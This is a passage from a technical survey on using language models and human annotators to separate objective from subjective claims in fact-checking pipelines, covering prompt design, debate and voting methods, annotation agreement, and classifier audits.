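Annotation guidelines don't always make good prompts. In *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, Majer and Šnajder (2024) turned the guidelines of five datasets into prompts at four levels of detail, from a bare question to nearly the full guidelines with examples. Three of the datasets have labels for whether a sentence contains a factual claim, which is close to the distinction a filter must make.

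Giving GPT-4 Turbo the full guidelines instead of only the question raised its F1 score for factual claims from 0.833 to 0.919 on sentences from US presidential debates. On governors' speeches, the full guidelines lowered the score from 0.844 to 0.563, below the 0.78 that a program would have scored by labeling every sentence factual.

Majer and Šnajder kept the procedure from the guidelines for the speeches, which let annotators answer "maybe" and then say whether the sentence leaned toward fact or opinion. At every level of detail above the bare question, all three of their models misclassified the same 65 sentences. The models rejected all of these sentences, which the experts considered factual, including "We are finally going to fix the darn roads." They apparently applied the requirement for specific information more strictly than the experts did. A team that turns its guidelines into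 a prompt should therefore check whether the share of rejected statements jumps.

The gains on the debates may be inflated, because that dataset had been public for years and the GPT models may have been trained on it.

### Surrounding context

Majer and Šnajder also added neighboring sentences to the prompts. On the governors' speeches, one sentence before and one after raised GPT-4 Turbo's score with the full guidelines from 0.563 to 0.727. On the debates, four preceding statements lowered that score from 0.919 to 0.862 and GPT-3.5's from 0.872 to 0.513. Adding the speaker's name and party instead of neighboring sentences changed GPT-4 Turbo's scores by 0.03 or less.

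The speeches contain many sentences like "we got it done", which are hard to judge without knowing what "it" refers to. In the debates, the preceding statements may come from an opponent or the moderator, and a weak model may judge those instead of the target sentence. A claim filter's prompt should therefore put the source sentence and the user's question under a different heading from the claim and state that only the claim needs a label.

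### Rewriting the sentence and arguing both sides

Sahitaj, Li and colleagues (2025), in *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025*, developed three prompting strategies, none of which uses labeled training sentences:

- **Annotation** gives o3-mini 14 rules from the guidelines and asks for a verdict with an explanation, in a single call.
- **DoubleDown** has GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the sentence twice, once in a subjective and once in an objective style. A third call decides which version better preserves the original meaning.
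- **Perspective** has GPT-4.1-mini explain in one call why the sentence might be subjective and in another why it might be objective. A third call picks the more convincing analysis.

All three methods classified a sentence saying that a man named Blanco "established himself" early in his career while working for a production company. Annotation labeled it objective because it reports a fact about his career. DoubleDown also labeled it objective, because the original was closer to the plain rewrite than to the subjective one, which called the job a crucial turning point. Perspective labeled it subjective because people may disagree about what counts as being established.

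This statement is mixed, and a fact-checking pipeline that relied on Perspective's classification would discard the checkable claim about Blanco's employer. DoubleDown can fail if the model exaggerates the subjective version, because the objective version will then nearly always seem closer to the original sentence, even if that sentence contains an opinion.

The organizers accepted one system per track, and Sahitaj and colleagues entered only Annotation and fine-tuned encoders. Annotation scored 0.810 in Italian and 0.723 in English. The other two strategies have no official scores, but the team found Annotation more robust than either during development.

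CEA-LIST's debate method is similar to Perspective. One model generates reasons the sentence is subjective, another generates reasons it is objective, and a third classifies the sentence. The first two models receive the written criteria but no labeled examples, so adding a debate to the criteria appears to help about as much as adding six examples, but it takes three calls instead of one. Changing the two positions to "not subjective" and "not objective" gave 0.76, and using all four positions gave 0.74. The team concluded that debates did not substantially improve on ordinary prompts with examples.

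### AFaCTA

AFaCTA combines several of these ideas and uses the disagreement between them to find doubtful labels. Ni and colleagues built it to help annotators find factual claims in political speeches. For each sentence, a language model goes through three steps, with the sentences before and after as context:

1. **Direct question.** The model answers yes or no to whether the sentence contains any objective information.
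2. **Extraction.** The model separates the objective from the subjective content, writes out the factual part, and reasons about whether anyone could verify it. It then assigns the fact to one of five categories, such as a specific action, a statistic, a causal claim, an existing law or a specific plan, or to none of them.
3. **Debate.** One call argues that the sentence contains objective information and another argues that it doesn't. A judge reads both arguments and picks a side. The judge then decides again with the arguments in the opposite order.

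In one of the paper's examples, a governor gives thanks that the storms killed no one and calls it heartening to hear of Alaskans helping each other. The extraction step discards the gratitude and keeps the claim that nobody died, which official records can confirm.

The first two steps contribute one vote each and the two judgments contribute half a vote each, for a total of three. A sentence counts as factual if it gets more than 1.5 votes. For example, if the direct answer is yes, the extraction finds nothing verifiable, and the judge's verdict changes with the order, the total is 1.5 and the label is "not factual". Ni and colleagues chose this tie rule at random and recommend giving tied sentences to a person.

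Swapping the arguments is necessary because models often favor whichever argument comes first or last. Two small open models, Llama 2 13B and Zephyr 7B, gave inconsistent verdicts after the swap in 99% and 97% of cases.

#### What agreement predicts

Two experts labeled 816 sentences from governors' 2022 speeches and settled their disagreements by discussion. Ni and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with the experts' final labels, separately for the sentences on which all the votes agreed and for the rest. The table gives the experts' accuracy on the same groups, based on the labels each expert chose before the discussion.

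| Sentences | Number | GPT-4 | Average expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 816 | 86.3% | 92.8% |
| All votes agree | 398 | 98.5% | 94.9% |
| Votes differ | 418 | 74.6% | 90.8% |

GPT-4 made about 112 errors, all but six of them on sentences where the votes differed. A team could therefore accept the unanimous labels and have people review the others, which would halve the manual work. A small test on 140 tweets showed the same pattern, with 96.3% accuracy on unanimous labels and 72.9% on the rest. On the speeches, the weaker GPT-3.5 was only 90.4% accurate when its votes agreed, so a team should measure the accuracy of unanimous labels for its own model.

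Voting hardly improved the labels. GPT-4's direct answer was 85.5% accurate, less than a percentage point below the combined result, while extraction was 79.9% accurate and the debate 73.3%. The researchers estimate that the second and third steps use about 6.5 and 8.5 times as many tokens as the first. These extra steps mainly help identify which labels are doubtful.

These figures give mixed evidence on whether a model should reason before it answers. GPT-4 did better with an immediate yes or no than with the step-by-step extraction, but GPT-3.5 did worse, scoring 73.2% with the immediate answer and 78.1% with the extraction. Meyer and Roth's experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning first, because they required the explanation before the label with the bare question but after it with the full guidelines. Neither study tested models trained to reason at length before answering, as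 many recent ones are.

Asking a model the same question many times works less well than asking it different questions. Ni and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the direct question 11 times, generating new reasoning each time. All 11 answers agreed on 58% of the sentences, but only about 84% of these unanimous labels were correct. A model that misinterprets a sentence will probably repeat the error when asked the same question again, while extraction and debate give it other chances to correct the error.

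Some errors occur in every vote even when the prompts use different questions. Four of the six unanimous errors were sentences that GPT-4 labeled as factual because of trivial or vague details, such as a list of mountain names. The other two needed more context than the neighboring sentences provided. If the prompts define the classes badly, every vote can produce the same wrong label every time, so a team should also review a sample of the unanimous labels.

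AFaCTA labels a sentence as factual if it contains any verifiable information, even if the sentence is mostly subjective. This is useful for choosing which sentences to decompose into claims. Filtering the finished claims would require prompts that test whether the whole claim is objective.

### Fine-tuning instead of prompting

A fine-tuned encoder trains quickly and takes little compute to run. Meyer and Roth trained each encoder in about two minutes on one graphics processor, using the 830 English training sentences. An ordinary fine-tuned BERT scored 0.71 on the test set, compared with 0.72 for Gemini with the full guidelines. Meyer and Roth's entry, which combined the votes of three BERT models with extra information about wording, bias and persuasion techniques, scored 0.75.

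Using Gemini as a second checker that could confirm or reject the vote's labels lowered macro-F1 on all three sets, from 0.80 to 0.75, from 0.71 to 0.68 and from 0.75 to 0.72. Adding a language model to a better classifier therefore does not always improve the results. In CEA-LIST's ensemble, each model had one of five votes, so no single model could overrule the others.

Majer and Šnajder's results agree with the competition's. Fine-tuned BERT scored higher than the best prompt on the presidential debates (0.956 against 0.919) and the governors' speeches (0.881 against 0.844), but lower on tweets about COVID-19 (0.773 against 0.807). They doubt that advantages this small justify the cost of labeling training data by hand.

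Fine-tuned models depend more on label quality than prompted ones. CEA-LIST's team found Arabic sentences whose labels seemed to contradict the guidelines, including an announcement of a World Cup broadcast labeled subjective. They partly attribute their ten-point lead in Arabic to these labels, because a model prompted with six examples has fewer bad labels to learn from than one trained on thousands.

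A prompted model can also label training data for a smaller classifier. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on sentences where AFaCTA's votes were unanimous, and it performed almost as well as RoBERTa trained on data that included human corrections. Classifiers trained on both kinds of data beat GPT-4's combined votes. Training on AFaCTA's labels for sentences where the votes differed worked much worse. Training a classifier on model-labeled data is probably the most economical approach for a team that must filter millions of claims, but the classifier will learn whatever definition the prompt contained.

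### Prompts with different definitions

Suppose a model writes, "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment." Economists have studied this for decades and still disagree, partly because the effect may depend on the size of the increase and the local labor market.

CEA-LIST's extended prompt makes this claim easy to classify. The claim is objective, even though economists dispute it, because it presents factual information and contains no intensifier or opinion of the author's. A model that follows the prompt will therefore keep it for fact-checking.

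The four questions from Bouchard and colleagues give a less certain result. Employment is measurable, the claim has no evaluative term, and whether jobs disappear doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But people can reasonably disagree about the claim, which the prompt treats as a sign of subjectivity, and the prompt has no rule for weighing the four answers. A model that gives the most weight to the disagreement will remove the claim.

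The choice of definition can change a score. Suppose an answer on economics makes ten claims. Seven are uncontroversial, and the evidence supports six of them. Three are contested, and the evidence supports one. CEA-LIST's definition keeps all ten claims, so the precision is 7/10 = 0.70. If a classifier removes the contested claims, the precision is 6/7 ≈ 0.86, even though both filters worked as their prompts required.

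The prompts also differ on other kinds of claim. The table compares these prompts with the one for AFaCTA's extraction step. The table's verdicts are based on the prompts' wording, and a model might decide differently.

| Claim | CEA-LIST | Bouchard and colleagues | AFaCTA, extraction step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the minimum wage reduces employment. | Objective: debatable information counts. | Unclear: people can reasonably disagree. | Verifiable: causal claims are a category of fact. |
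| The company will open a plant in Ohio in 2027. | Subjective: predictions count as speculation. | Unclear: no evidence could prove it yet. | Verifiable: specific plans are a category of fact. |
| The reviewer called the film beautiful. | Objective: this is reported speech. | Unclear: "beautiful" is a listed evaluative term. | Verifiable: someone's words are on record. |
| The town was so damaged that the school closed. | Possibly subjective: "so damaged" is an intensifier. | Probably objective: it has no evaluative term. | Verifiable: a school closure is a specific event. |

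*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on making long answers more accurate, takes its classification prompt from the FactBench benchmark. The prompt excludes claims with words such as "attractive" and "significant" unless the claim defines them in measurable terms, but it allows "more suitable" and "more viable" if economic, physical or scientific conditions give them a clear direction. "Solar power is more viable in Arizona than in Norway" would pass. The prompt also excludes claims with unclear references, such as "the war" without saying which one. Many of the claims it removes may therefore be unclear rather than subjective, so the share removed can't be used to estimate how many opinions a model produces.

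*Peerify* defines a reviewer's claim as factual if its validity rests on something observable in the manuscript, such as a missing experiment. Judgments about novelty that the manuscript alone cannot resolve are subjective. A claim that someone else published the method first is objective in the ordinary sense, since an earlier publication could prove it, but it could count as subjective under this definition. This is reasonable for a benchmark that supplies only the manuscript, but in a pipeline with web search, the same rule would remove claims that the verifier could have checked.

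A better prompt should settle such cases explicitly. For the definition of "objective" used here, the instructions could read:

> Label the claim "objective" if evidence could in principle settle it for people who agree on what its words mean, even if that evidence is hard to find. False claims and claims that experts dispute can be objective. If the claim reports someone's opinion, judge whether the report could be checked, not whether the opinion is right. Label claims about future events "prediction". Label the claim "subjective" if settling it would require a judgment of taste, value or importance.

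This wording is untested. The results above suggest adding six or more labeled claims to show how the rules apply, including at least one false claim, one disputed causal claim and one reported opinion.

### From news sentences to model-written claims

The scores above may not carry over to short claims from language models, for several reasons.

The English test sentences averaged about 29 tokens, and many joined a fact to a comment. Decomposition into shorter claims separates most such combinations, which should make classification easier, but it also removes clues. "Emory University has a strong athletics program" contains only one evaluative word, "strong", whereas a journalist with a strong opinion usually leaves several signs of it in one sentence.

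The labels also don't quite match what a fact-checker needs. News annotators judged whether a sentence revealed its author's viewpoint, so their rules cover sarcasm, rhetorical questions and insults, which are rare in encyclopedic answers. Their rules also count statements of the author's private feelings as objective, so a classifier could follow the rules perfectly and still pass claims that no evidence could settle.

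Models can also misjudge whose opinion a statement expresses. Meyer and Roth found that Gemini often confused the author's opinions with those of people quoted in the text. Quotation marks in news articles give some indication that the words are someone else's, but a decomposition model may drop them along with the speaker's name.

Opinions are much rarer in some model output than in news. In the English test set, 28% of the news sentences were subjective, but Factcheck-Bench annotators found opinions in only 2.4% of the claims from ChatGPT's answers. Suppose 1,000 claims include 30 opinions, and a classifier performs as well as GPT-4o-mini did with six examples, catching 60% of the subjective statements and wrongly rejecting 9% of the objective ones. It would remove 18 opinions and about 87 objective claims. More than four fifths of the claims it removed should have been kept, even though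 the same error rates gave a respectable macro-F1 of 0.76 on news.

Some of the findings should depend less on the kind of text. Models favor arguments by position regardless of topic, and developers need written criteria wherever a model's idea of "subjective" differs from theirs. Worked examples will probably help too, but they should come from the claims that the pipeline produces. A classifier given six newspaper sentences would learn what opinions look like in journalism and might miss the mild praise that language models tend to write.

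## Making the human labels

A team needs claims labeled by people, both as worked examples for a prompt and to test a classifier. If two careful people label the same claim differently, the team can't tell whether a classifier that matches only one of them is wrong. The labeling procedure therefore has to produce similar results when different people follow it.

Labeling starts with a written definition and a pilot round, which shows where the definition needs extra rules. At least two people then label each item independently, and the team measures how often they agree and settles disagreements by a fixed process. *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (Antici, Galassi and colleagues, 2023) follows all of these steps and publishes its labeling rules, which the CheckThat! competition later adopted.

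### Two pilots and a final round

The seven annotators had near-native English and backgrounds in linguistics or computing. They worked on articles about controversial political topics, where opinions are common. They labeled a sentence subjective if personal feelings, tastes or opinions shaped its content, and objective otherwise.

Antici and colleagues used prescriptive annotation, in which researchers define each label and annotators apply that definition even if their own intuition differs. The alternative is to record each annotator's own view. A filter needs prescriptive labels because a score must be based on one definition. When annotators disagree under this approach, usually someone has made a mistake or the rules have a gap.

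In the first pilot, the annotators labeled 270 sentences without seeing the rest of the article. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.40. The group then discussed the ambiguous sentences and added rules for speculation, biased language, emotions and conclusions backed by evidence.

The second pilot tested whether context helps. Half of the annotators saw 70 sentences within their articles, and the other half saw only the sentences. Alpha was 0.38 with context and 0.53 without it. In the discussion afterwards, the team found that annotators were more inclined to call an ambiguous sentence subjective when they saw clearly subjective ones nearby. Reading the articles also took more work, so the team left context out of the final round.

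This is weak evidence against giving annotators context in general, because it comes from only 70 sentences and three or four people per group. Annotators who label claims for a filter should still see the same source sentence and question as the classifier, but use them only to work out what the claim means.

For the final corpus of 1,049 sentences, two people labeled each sentence and then discussed the ones they found ambiguous. If they still disagreed, a third person decided. Alpha rose from 0.51 before the discussion to 0.83 after it. Given the corpus's final mix of labels, this means the pairs disagreed on roughly 23% of sentences before the discussion and 8% after.

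The 0.83 shows that most disputes could be resolved, but it doesn't measure how consistently people apply the rules, because the annotators had talked to each other. Someone who worked alone from the guidelines would probably agree with them at a level closer to 0.51. A team should publish both figures and compare its classifier's agreement with the one measured before discussion.

Antici and colleagues also marked the 89 sentences that needed a third annotator to break a tie. Seventy of these were labeled subjective and 19 objective, so these votes decided 17% of the subjective labels but only 3% of the objective ones. Marking disputed sentences lets a team score its classifier with and without them.

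### Which rules suit fact-checking

The questions "Is the author being subjective?" and "Could evidence settle the claim?" often have the same answer, but the hard cases in the guidelines show where they differ.

| Case | Example from the guidelines | News label | Label for fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported opinion | Frank Drake believed that other intelligent beings had to exist. | Objective | Objective. Check whether Drake believed it. |
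| Author's own emotion | "I was definitely surprised at how emotional I felt" | Objective | Objective but not verifiable. |
| Speculation that draws a conclusion | "Putin will hope to sow uncertainty" | Subjective | Objective but not yet verifiable. Label it a prediction. |
| Speculation that leaves the question open | Ukraine "may well have more troops available than Russia now". | Objective | Objective. Troop estimates bear on it. |
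| Conclusion backed by evidence | The fall of the yen has made travel to Japan more accessible. | Objective | Objective, with or without the backing. |
| Exhortation | "The West should arm Ukraine faster." | Subjective | Subjective. |
| Loaded wording around a fact | It is a "sad truth" that many villages in part of Portugal are dying. | Subjective | Mixed. Delete "sad truth" and check what is happening to the villages. |

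The guidelines treat a sentence in quotation marks as objective, even if it doesn't name the speaker. For example, a quoted sentence that calls a man named Crosbie extremely violent is objective, though it doesn't identify who said so. Without the quotation marks, annotators would have to judge the accusation itself. This rule suits fact-checking as long as the claim being checked still names the speaker.

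Antici and colleagues label writers' statements about their own emotions as objective because writers are the most reliable source on them. They point out that Janyce Wiebe and colleagues made the opposite choice in a 1999 study. For fact-checking, such statements need a separate label for whether they can be verified, but fact-checkers may be able to verify statements about other people's emotions from letters or interviews.

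The speculation rule is the least suitable for fact-checking. Under this rule, a confident guess is labeled subjective, but the same guess can be labeled objective if the writer leaves the question open. A filter trained on these labels could discard confident guesses and keep hedged ones.

Conclusions backed by evidence should stay in the score, as they do in the news corpus, but the author should not have to supply the evidence. A claim that the weak yen made Japan cheaper to visit is just as checkable without it, and unsupported conclusions most need checking. Decomposition would often separate a conclusion from its evidence anyway.

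The rules on tone cause a similar problem. Under them, sarcasm, insults or hyperbole make a whole sentence subjective, even if it also contains a factual claim. One example sentence mocks priests and bishops for cowering before "a common flu", but evidence can settle how dangerous the disease was. Annotators who label claims for a fact-checking filter should ignore the tone if the sentence would still make a checkable claim without it.

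Labels made for one purpose can mislead a team that uses them for another. When annotators for *VISTA* (2025) relabeled existing dialogue data, they changed the labels on 26.4% of turns, mostly from verifiable to unverifiable.

### How far trained annotators agree

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) gave annotators a short definition, told them that no text has a single correct rating, and asked them to rate each text from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). This approach is the opposite of prescriptive annotation.

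In a pilot with 60 texts, two annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Three new annotators scored the full dataset of 1,000 texts, which were more varied and included news, opinion pieces, advertisements and forum posts. Their correlations were lower, between 0.53 and 0.63. A small pilot can make a task look easier than it is, so a team should run its pilot on the full range of claims it expects.

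For 220 texts, one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Four months later, two of the annotators rated these texts again, along with 30 others for comparison. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. Some of the improvement was to be expected, because unusually large disagreements tend to shrink when texts are rated again. The low agreement with their own earlier scores is more worrying, because it means that part of the disagreement between annotators comes from each annotator's own inconsistency.

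One annotator suspected that the order of the texts affected their ratings. After several subjective texts in a row, they started looking for signs of objectivity and may have rated the next text as more objective than usual. In Antici and colleagues' second pilot, by contrast, items surrounded by subjective text seemed more likely to be labeled subjective. Giving each annotator the items in a different random order won't remove such effects, but it keeps them from biasing everyone's label for an item in the same way.

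Another annotator wondered whether "all humans have a right to clean drinking water" is objective. The sentence can be checked if it is read as a claim about law, since the United Nations General Assembly recognized such a right in 2010, but not if it is read as a moral claim. Even careful annotators can disagree on it unless they have a rule for which reading to use.

Gailit and colleagues also had GPT-5 score all the texts three times. The three runs correlated at about 0.98, and their average correlated with individual annotators at 0.60 to 0.80, which is at least as good as the annotators' agreement with each other. But GPT-5 gave high subjectivity scores to news stories that consisted mostly of quotations, while people treated the quotations as reporting. On one such story, the model's score differed from the human average by 70 points. It also gave less weight than people did to slang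 and emoticons. A test set should include enough reported opinions to measure the model's errors on them separately, because the overall correlation can be good even when the model is consistently wrong about one kind of text.

#### Parliamentary speech

In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025) had linguists label almost 5,000 Hebrew sentences from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. To measure agreement, three of the linguists labeled the same 100 sentences. The team could use only 65 of these, because the annotators had split the other 35 into different claims. Anyone testing a claim filter can avoid this loss by giving all annotators the same list of claims to label.

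The main label had three values: worth checking, not worth checking, and not a factual proposition. All three linguists chose the same value for 57% of the 65 sentences, and two of the three agreed on the rest. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.58 across pairs of linguists.

Agreement depended heavily on what the linguists were labeling. All three agreed on every detail of the time expressions in 92% of sentences, of the quantities in 68%, and of the speaker's stance in 35%. These groups contain different numbers of features, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, it is easier to agree on an explicit date than on a speaker's attitude, and judging objectivity is more like judging attitude.

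Like other check-worthiness labels, the Knesset labels would not work as a test for an opinion filter. In the definitions that Goldin and colleagues gave to language models, "not worth checking" includes both obvious truths, such as the sun rising in the east, and opinions, such as chocolate ice cream being the best dessert. They tried GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and the models' agreement with the linguists reached a kappa of at most 0.28.

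#### Thresholds

Annotators who agree on a definition and the facts can still disagree about how strictly to apply the definition. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who verified claims in AI-written news reached an alpha of only 0.39 on the test set. Their written reasons showed that most disagreements were about thresholds, such as how many countries count as "most states". Those experts were judging whether claims were true, but the same problem arises when annotators decide whether "a lot" or "important" makes a claim subjective. The guidelines should state how to treat the most common vague words and, for each, give an example of a claim it makes subjective and one it doesn't.

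### How the public sorts facts from opinions

People who get a definition but no training often misclassify some statements. For Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), 5,035 American adults classified five factual and five opinion statements, with instructions explaining that a factual statement could be inaccurate. Only 26% classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% classified all five opinions correctly.

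Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, analyzed a 2019 survey of 2,500 people that reused these ten statements and added two. The average respondent got 59.9% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Six or fewer of the 12 were right for 45.7% of respondents, compared with about 61% if everyone had guessed.

The table shows the share of people who classified a statement correctly. The party figures are from a chapter of the Pew report, *Republicans and Democrats more likely to classify a news statement as factual* (2018).

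| Statement | Type | Pew, 2018 | Survey of 2019 | Democrats (Pew) | Republicans (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama was born in the United States. | Factual | 77% | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Immigrants in the US illegally have some constitutional rights. | Factual | 54% | 54% | 65% | 43% |
| ISIS lost a significant portion of its territory in 2017. | Factual | 68% | 73% | 66% | 72% |
| The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old. | Factual, false | – | 26% | – | – |
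| Immigrants in the US illegally are a very big problem. | Opinion | 68% | 59% | 81% | 49% |
| A $15 minimum wage is essential for the economy's health. | Opinion | 73% | 69% | 62% | 83% |

The claim about the Earth's age had the worst result, probably because many people call a claim an opinion when they think it is false. A classifier that learned this mistake would leave false claims out of fact-checking, so the score would not count them as errors. Annotators should therefore practice on several false claims before they start.

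Mettler and Mondak kept Pew's label for the statement about ISIS because ISIS had lost 95% of its territory by the end of 2017, but said that in retrospect they would call it borderline, since "significant" is a judgment. Pew included two statements that it considered borderline from the start, one of which was that voter fraud has "undermined" US elections. Most respondents called both opinions. Untrained people seem to treat vagueness as a sign of opinion, which would wrongly exclude some statements from fact-checking.

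#### The effect of party

Members of both parties were more likely to call a statement factual if it favored their side, whether or not it was factual. The largest gap was 32 points, on whether illegal immigration is a very big problem. Mettler and Mondak attribute 28.5% of responses to partisan error, although random guessing would produce about 11% on their measure. People who knew more about politics made fewer errors overall but almost as many partisan ones, so recruiting well-informed annotators won't solve this problem.

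Some of the gap between political camps comes from insincere answers. Graham and Yair (2025), in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, ran four survey experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel. Some respondents said whether they agreed with a statement or thought it accurate before they classified it. This removed the temptation to use the classification to express agreement, and the gap shrank. Graham and Yair estimate that insincere answers inflate the gap by 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel.

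But accuracy did not improve. Some people who had given a wrong answer for partisan reasons now gave the right one, but others had been right only because the correct answer suited their side. Asking annotators first whether they agree with a political claim is an easy way to reduce bias in their labels, but they still need rules and practice. A team should also recruit people with different politics and check whether their labels differ on claims that favor one party.

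### Independence and disputes

Annotators aren't independent if they see each other's labels or a model's answer. For *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), a study of claims that lack enough evidence, two people worked from packets without any model labels, predictions or existing answers. The researchers calculated agreement from these first labels before settling the differences. The same procedure makes sense for objectivity labels, since an annotator who sees that the classifier chose "subjective" may accept a doubtful label without much thought.

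The rule for resolving disagreements between annotators also affects the final labels. Discussion followed by a third vote worked for the news corpus. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) instead kept a claim as verifiable if at least one annotator marked it so, because most disagreements arose when someone overlooked a subtle verifiable claim. Its annotators agreed on 73.7% of claims.

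A team that is mainly worried about deleting facts can keep a claim if even one annotator calls it objective, but this rule also makes the classifier look worse at keeping facts. If two of three annotators call a claim subjective and the classifier removes it, the removal is correct by majority vote but a false exclusion under the one-vote rule. The team should choose its rule before it sees the classifier's results.

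### Graded labels or two labels

Gailit and colleagues argue that people perceive subjectivity as a matter of degree, so using only two categories loses information. "The film drags a little" and "the film is an insult to humanity" are both subjective, but annotators can rate them differently on a scale.

Forcing a yes or no can also make careful annotators disagree. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of short stories. In one summary, aliens abducted a character, but the story mentioned only strange figures. Many readers accept this as a fair reading, while others correctly object that the story never mentions aliens. The researchers therefore allow four labels: supported, unsupported, ambiguous, and "N/A" for comments meant as interpretation, such as a remark about the story's overall theme.

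They found four sources of ambiguity in the summaries:

- wording that overlaps with the story's but could mean something else
- a small detail that the summary assumes
- a missing step in the causes of an event
- an explicit statement of something that the story only implies

The first was the most common. Summaries written by people caused about as much disagreement as those written by models, so the problem isn't specific to model output.

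Subbiah and colleagues then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite ambiguous claims to match the story more closely. All three annotators agreed on 36% of the original claims and 57% of the rewritten ones. Rewriting is useful for finding out why annotators disagree, but a factuality score should not use the rewritten claims, because the model under test would get credit for corrections it didn't make. At least two annotators judged 20% of the original claims faithful to the story, compared with 89% of the rewritten ones.

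"Ambiguous" in this scheme also differs from the judgment made in objectivity filtering. The doubt is about whether the story supports the claim that the strange figures were aliens, which is not a matter of taste. The "N/A" status is closer to what a filter removes. A team that wants to record both ambiguity and objectivity should use separate fields.

The case for two labels is that calculating factual precision requires deciding whether to count each claim in the denominator, and a score of 60 out of 100 doesn't determine that. A cutoff at 50 would turn the scale into two labels, but people use scales differently. One Estonian annotator gave 625 of the 1,000 texts a score of exactly 0 or 100. Averages also hide disagreement, since a mean of 50 could come from three people who all chose 50 or from scores of 0, 50 and 100.

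A team could avoid the cutoff by weighting each claim by the share of annotators who call it objective. Suppose all three annotators call eight claims objective, and the evidence supports six of these. Two of the three also call a ninth, unsupported claim objective. With a majority vote, precision is 6/9 = 0.67. With weights, the ninth claim counts as two thirds of a claim, and precision is 6/8.67 = 0.69. The weighted figure uses more of the information in the labels, but readers can't trace it to a list of claims that someone checked.

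People also handle simple choices better. When Pew tested question wordings, respondents were much less likely to choose "opinion" if the options included two kinds of factual statement, accurate and inaccurate, but only one kind of opinion. More people skipped questions when there were four options. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, the two annotators agreed on the exact type of missing evidence in 55% of the cases that both considered insufficient. They agreed on a simpler two-way division in 93% of those cases.

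For a filter, it is probably best to use two labels, mark predictions separately, and store every annotator's answer. The team can then compute the score from the final labels and still see which claims annotators disagreed on.

Annotators could also mark claims they are unsure about. In *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of unsupported claims in model output, annotators agreed less on claims they had marked as uncertain. But in the Estonian dataset, confidence was almost unrelated to disagreement (correlation −0.09). A fourth annotator, who joined later, was "not at all certain" about 392 of the 1,000 texts but still agreed with the others about as much as they agreed with one another. Marking uncertainty may help a team choose which claims to discuss, but it can't replace a second annotator.

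## Auditing the classifier on model-written claims

A classifier that does well on news sentences may do worse on the short claims that a pipeline produces. To check, a team can have people label a sample of claims the classifier has labeled, then compare their labels with the classifier's. Opinions are usually rare in model output, which affects how the team should sample and which statistics are reliable.

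### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 claims, and careful annotators would call 50 of them subjective. The classifier removes 40 of these, along with 30 objective claims.

| | Classifier removes | Classifier keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective, according to people | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Objective, according to people | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

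The classifier and the annotators agree on 960 claims, or 96%, but 30 of the 70 claims the classifier removed, or 43%, should have stayed in the score. Overall agreement is high because most of the total consists of the 920 objective claims that the classifier kept, which are mostly easy cases. A classifier that labeled every claim objective would reach 95% agreement without identifying any opinions.

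Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the classifier had assigned its 70 "subjective" labels at random, it would have agreed with the annotators on 0.07 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.95 = 88.7% of claims. Kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

κ = (0.960 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.65

For the classifier that labels everything objective, the actual and the expected agreement are both 95%, so kappa is 0.

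Kappa is a better summary than raw agreement, but it doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error. A more cautious classifier that found only 26 of the 50 opinions and wrongly removed two objective claims would also have a kappa of about 0.65. The first classifier removes objective claims and the second lets opinions through, so they would distort a factuality score in different ways.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, has a similar weakness. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* uses it to test whether models can tell sentences about something observable in a video or other source from sentences that only reason about it. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 84.2%. An objectivity classifier with 84.2% accuracy on both classes would remove 42 of the 50 opinions above, but also about 150 objective claims, so almost four in five removals would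 be wrong.

The problem also occurs with real systems. In the evaluation by Metropolitansky and Larson, VeriScore and Factcheck-GPT were about equally accurate at recognizing sentences with a factual claim. But 36% of the sentences VeriScore left out contained a factual claim, compared with 10% for Factcheck-GPT.

An audit should therefore report the four counts in the table, or at least the share of removed claims that people call objective and the share of subjective claims that the classifier misses.

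### Drawing the sample

A team should save the claims and labels behind its published score and audit those, because a fresh run would produce different claims. Amatya and colleagues found that two scoring runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

Suppose the classifier has removed 700 of the pipeline's 10,000 claims, with the error rates above. A random sample of 300 claims would include only about 21 removed ones, of which about nine would be objective. From numbers this small, the team could conclude only that between 22% and 66% of all removals were wrong.

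A better sample has 150 claims that the classifier removed and 150 that it kept. If the classifier removed only 70, people can label all of them.

Amatya and colleagues used a design like this to check VeriScore's verdicts and their own relevance filter. They drew 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models they compared, spread them evenly over the four combinations of verdict and relevance label, and took no more than one claim from any answer. *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of claims from real ChatGPT conversations, similarly drew each claim for a given extraction method from a different conversation. Claims from one answer share a subject and a style, so ten claims from one admiring biography are less informative than one claim from each of ten answers.

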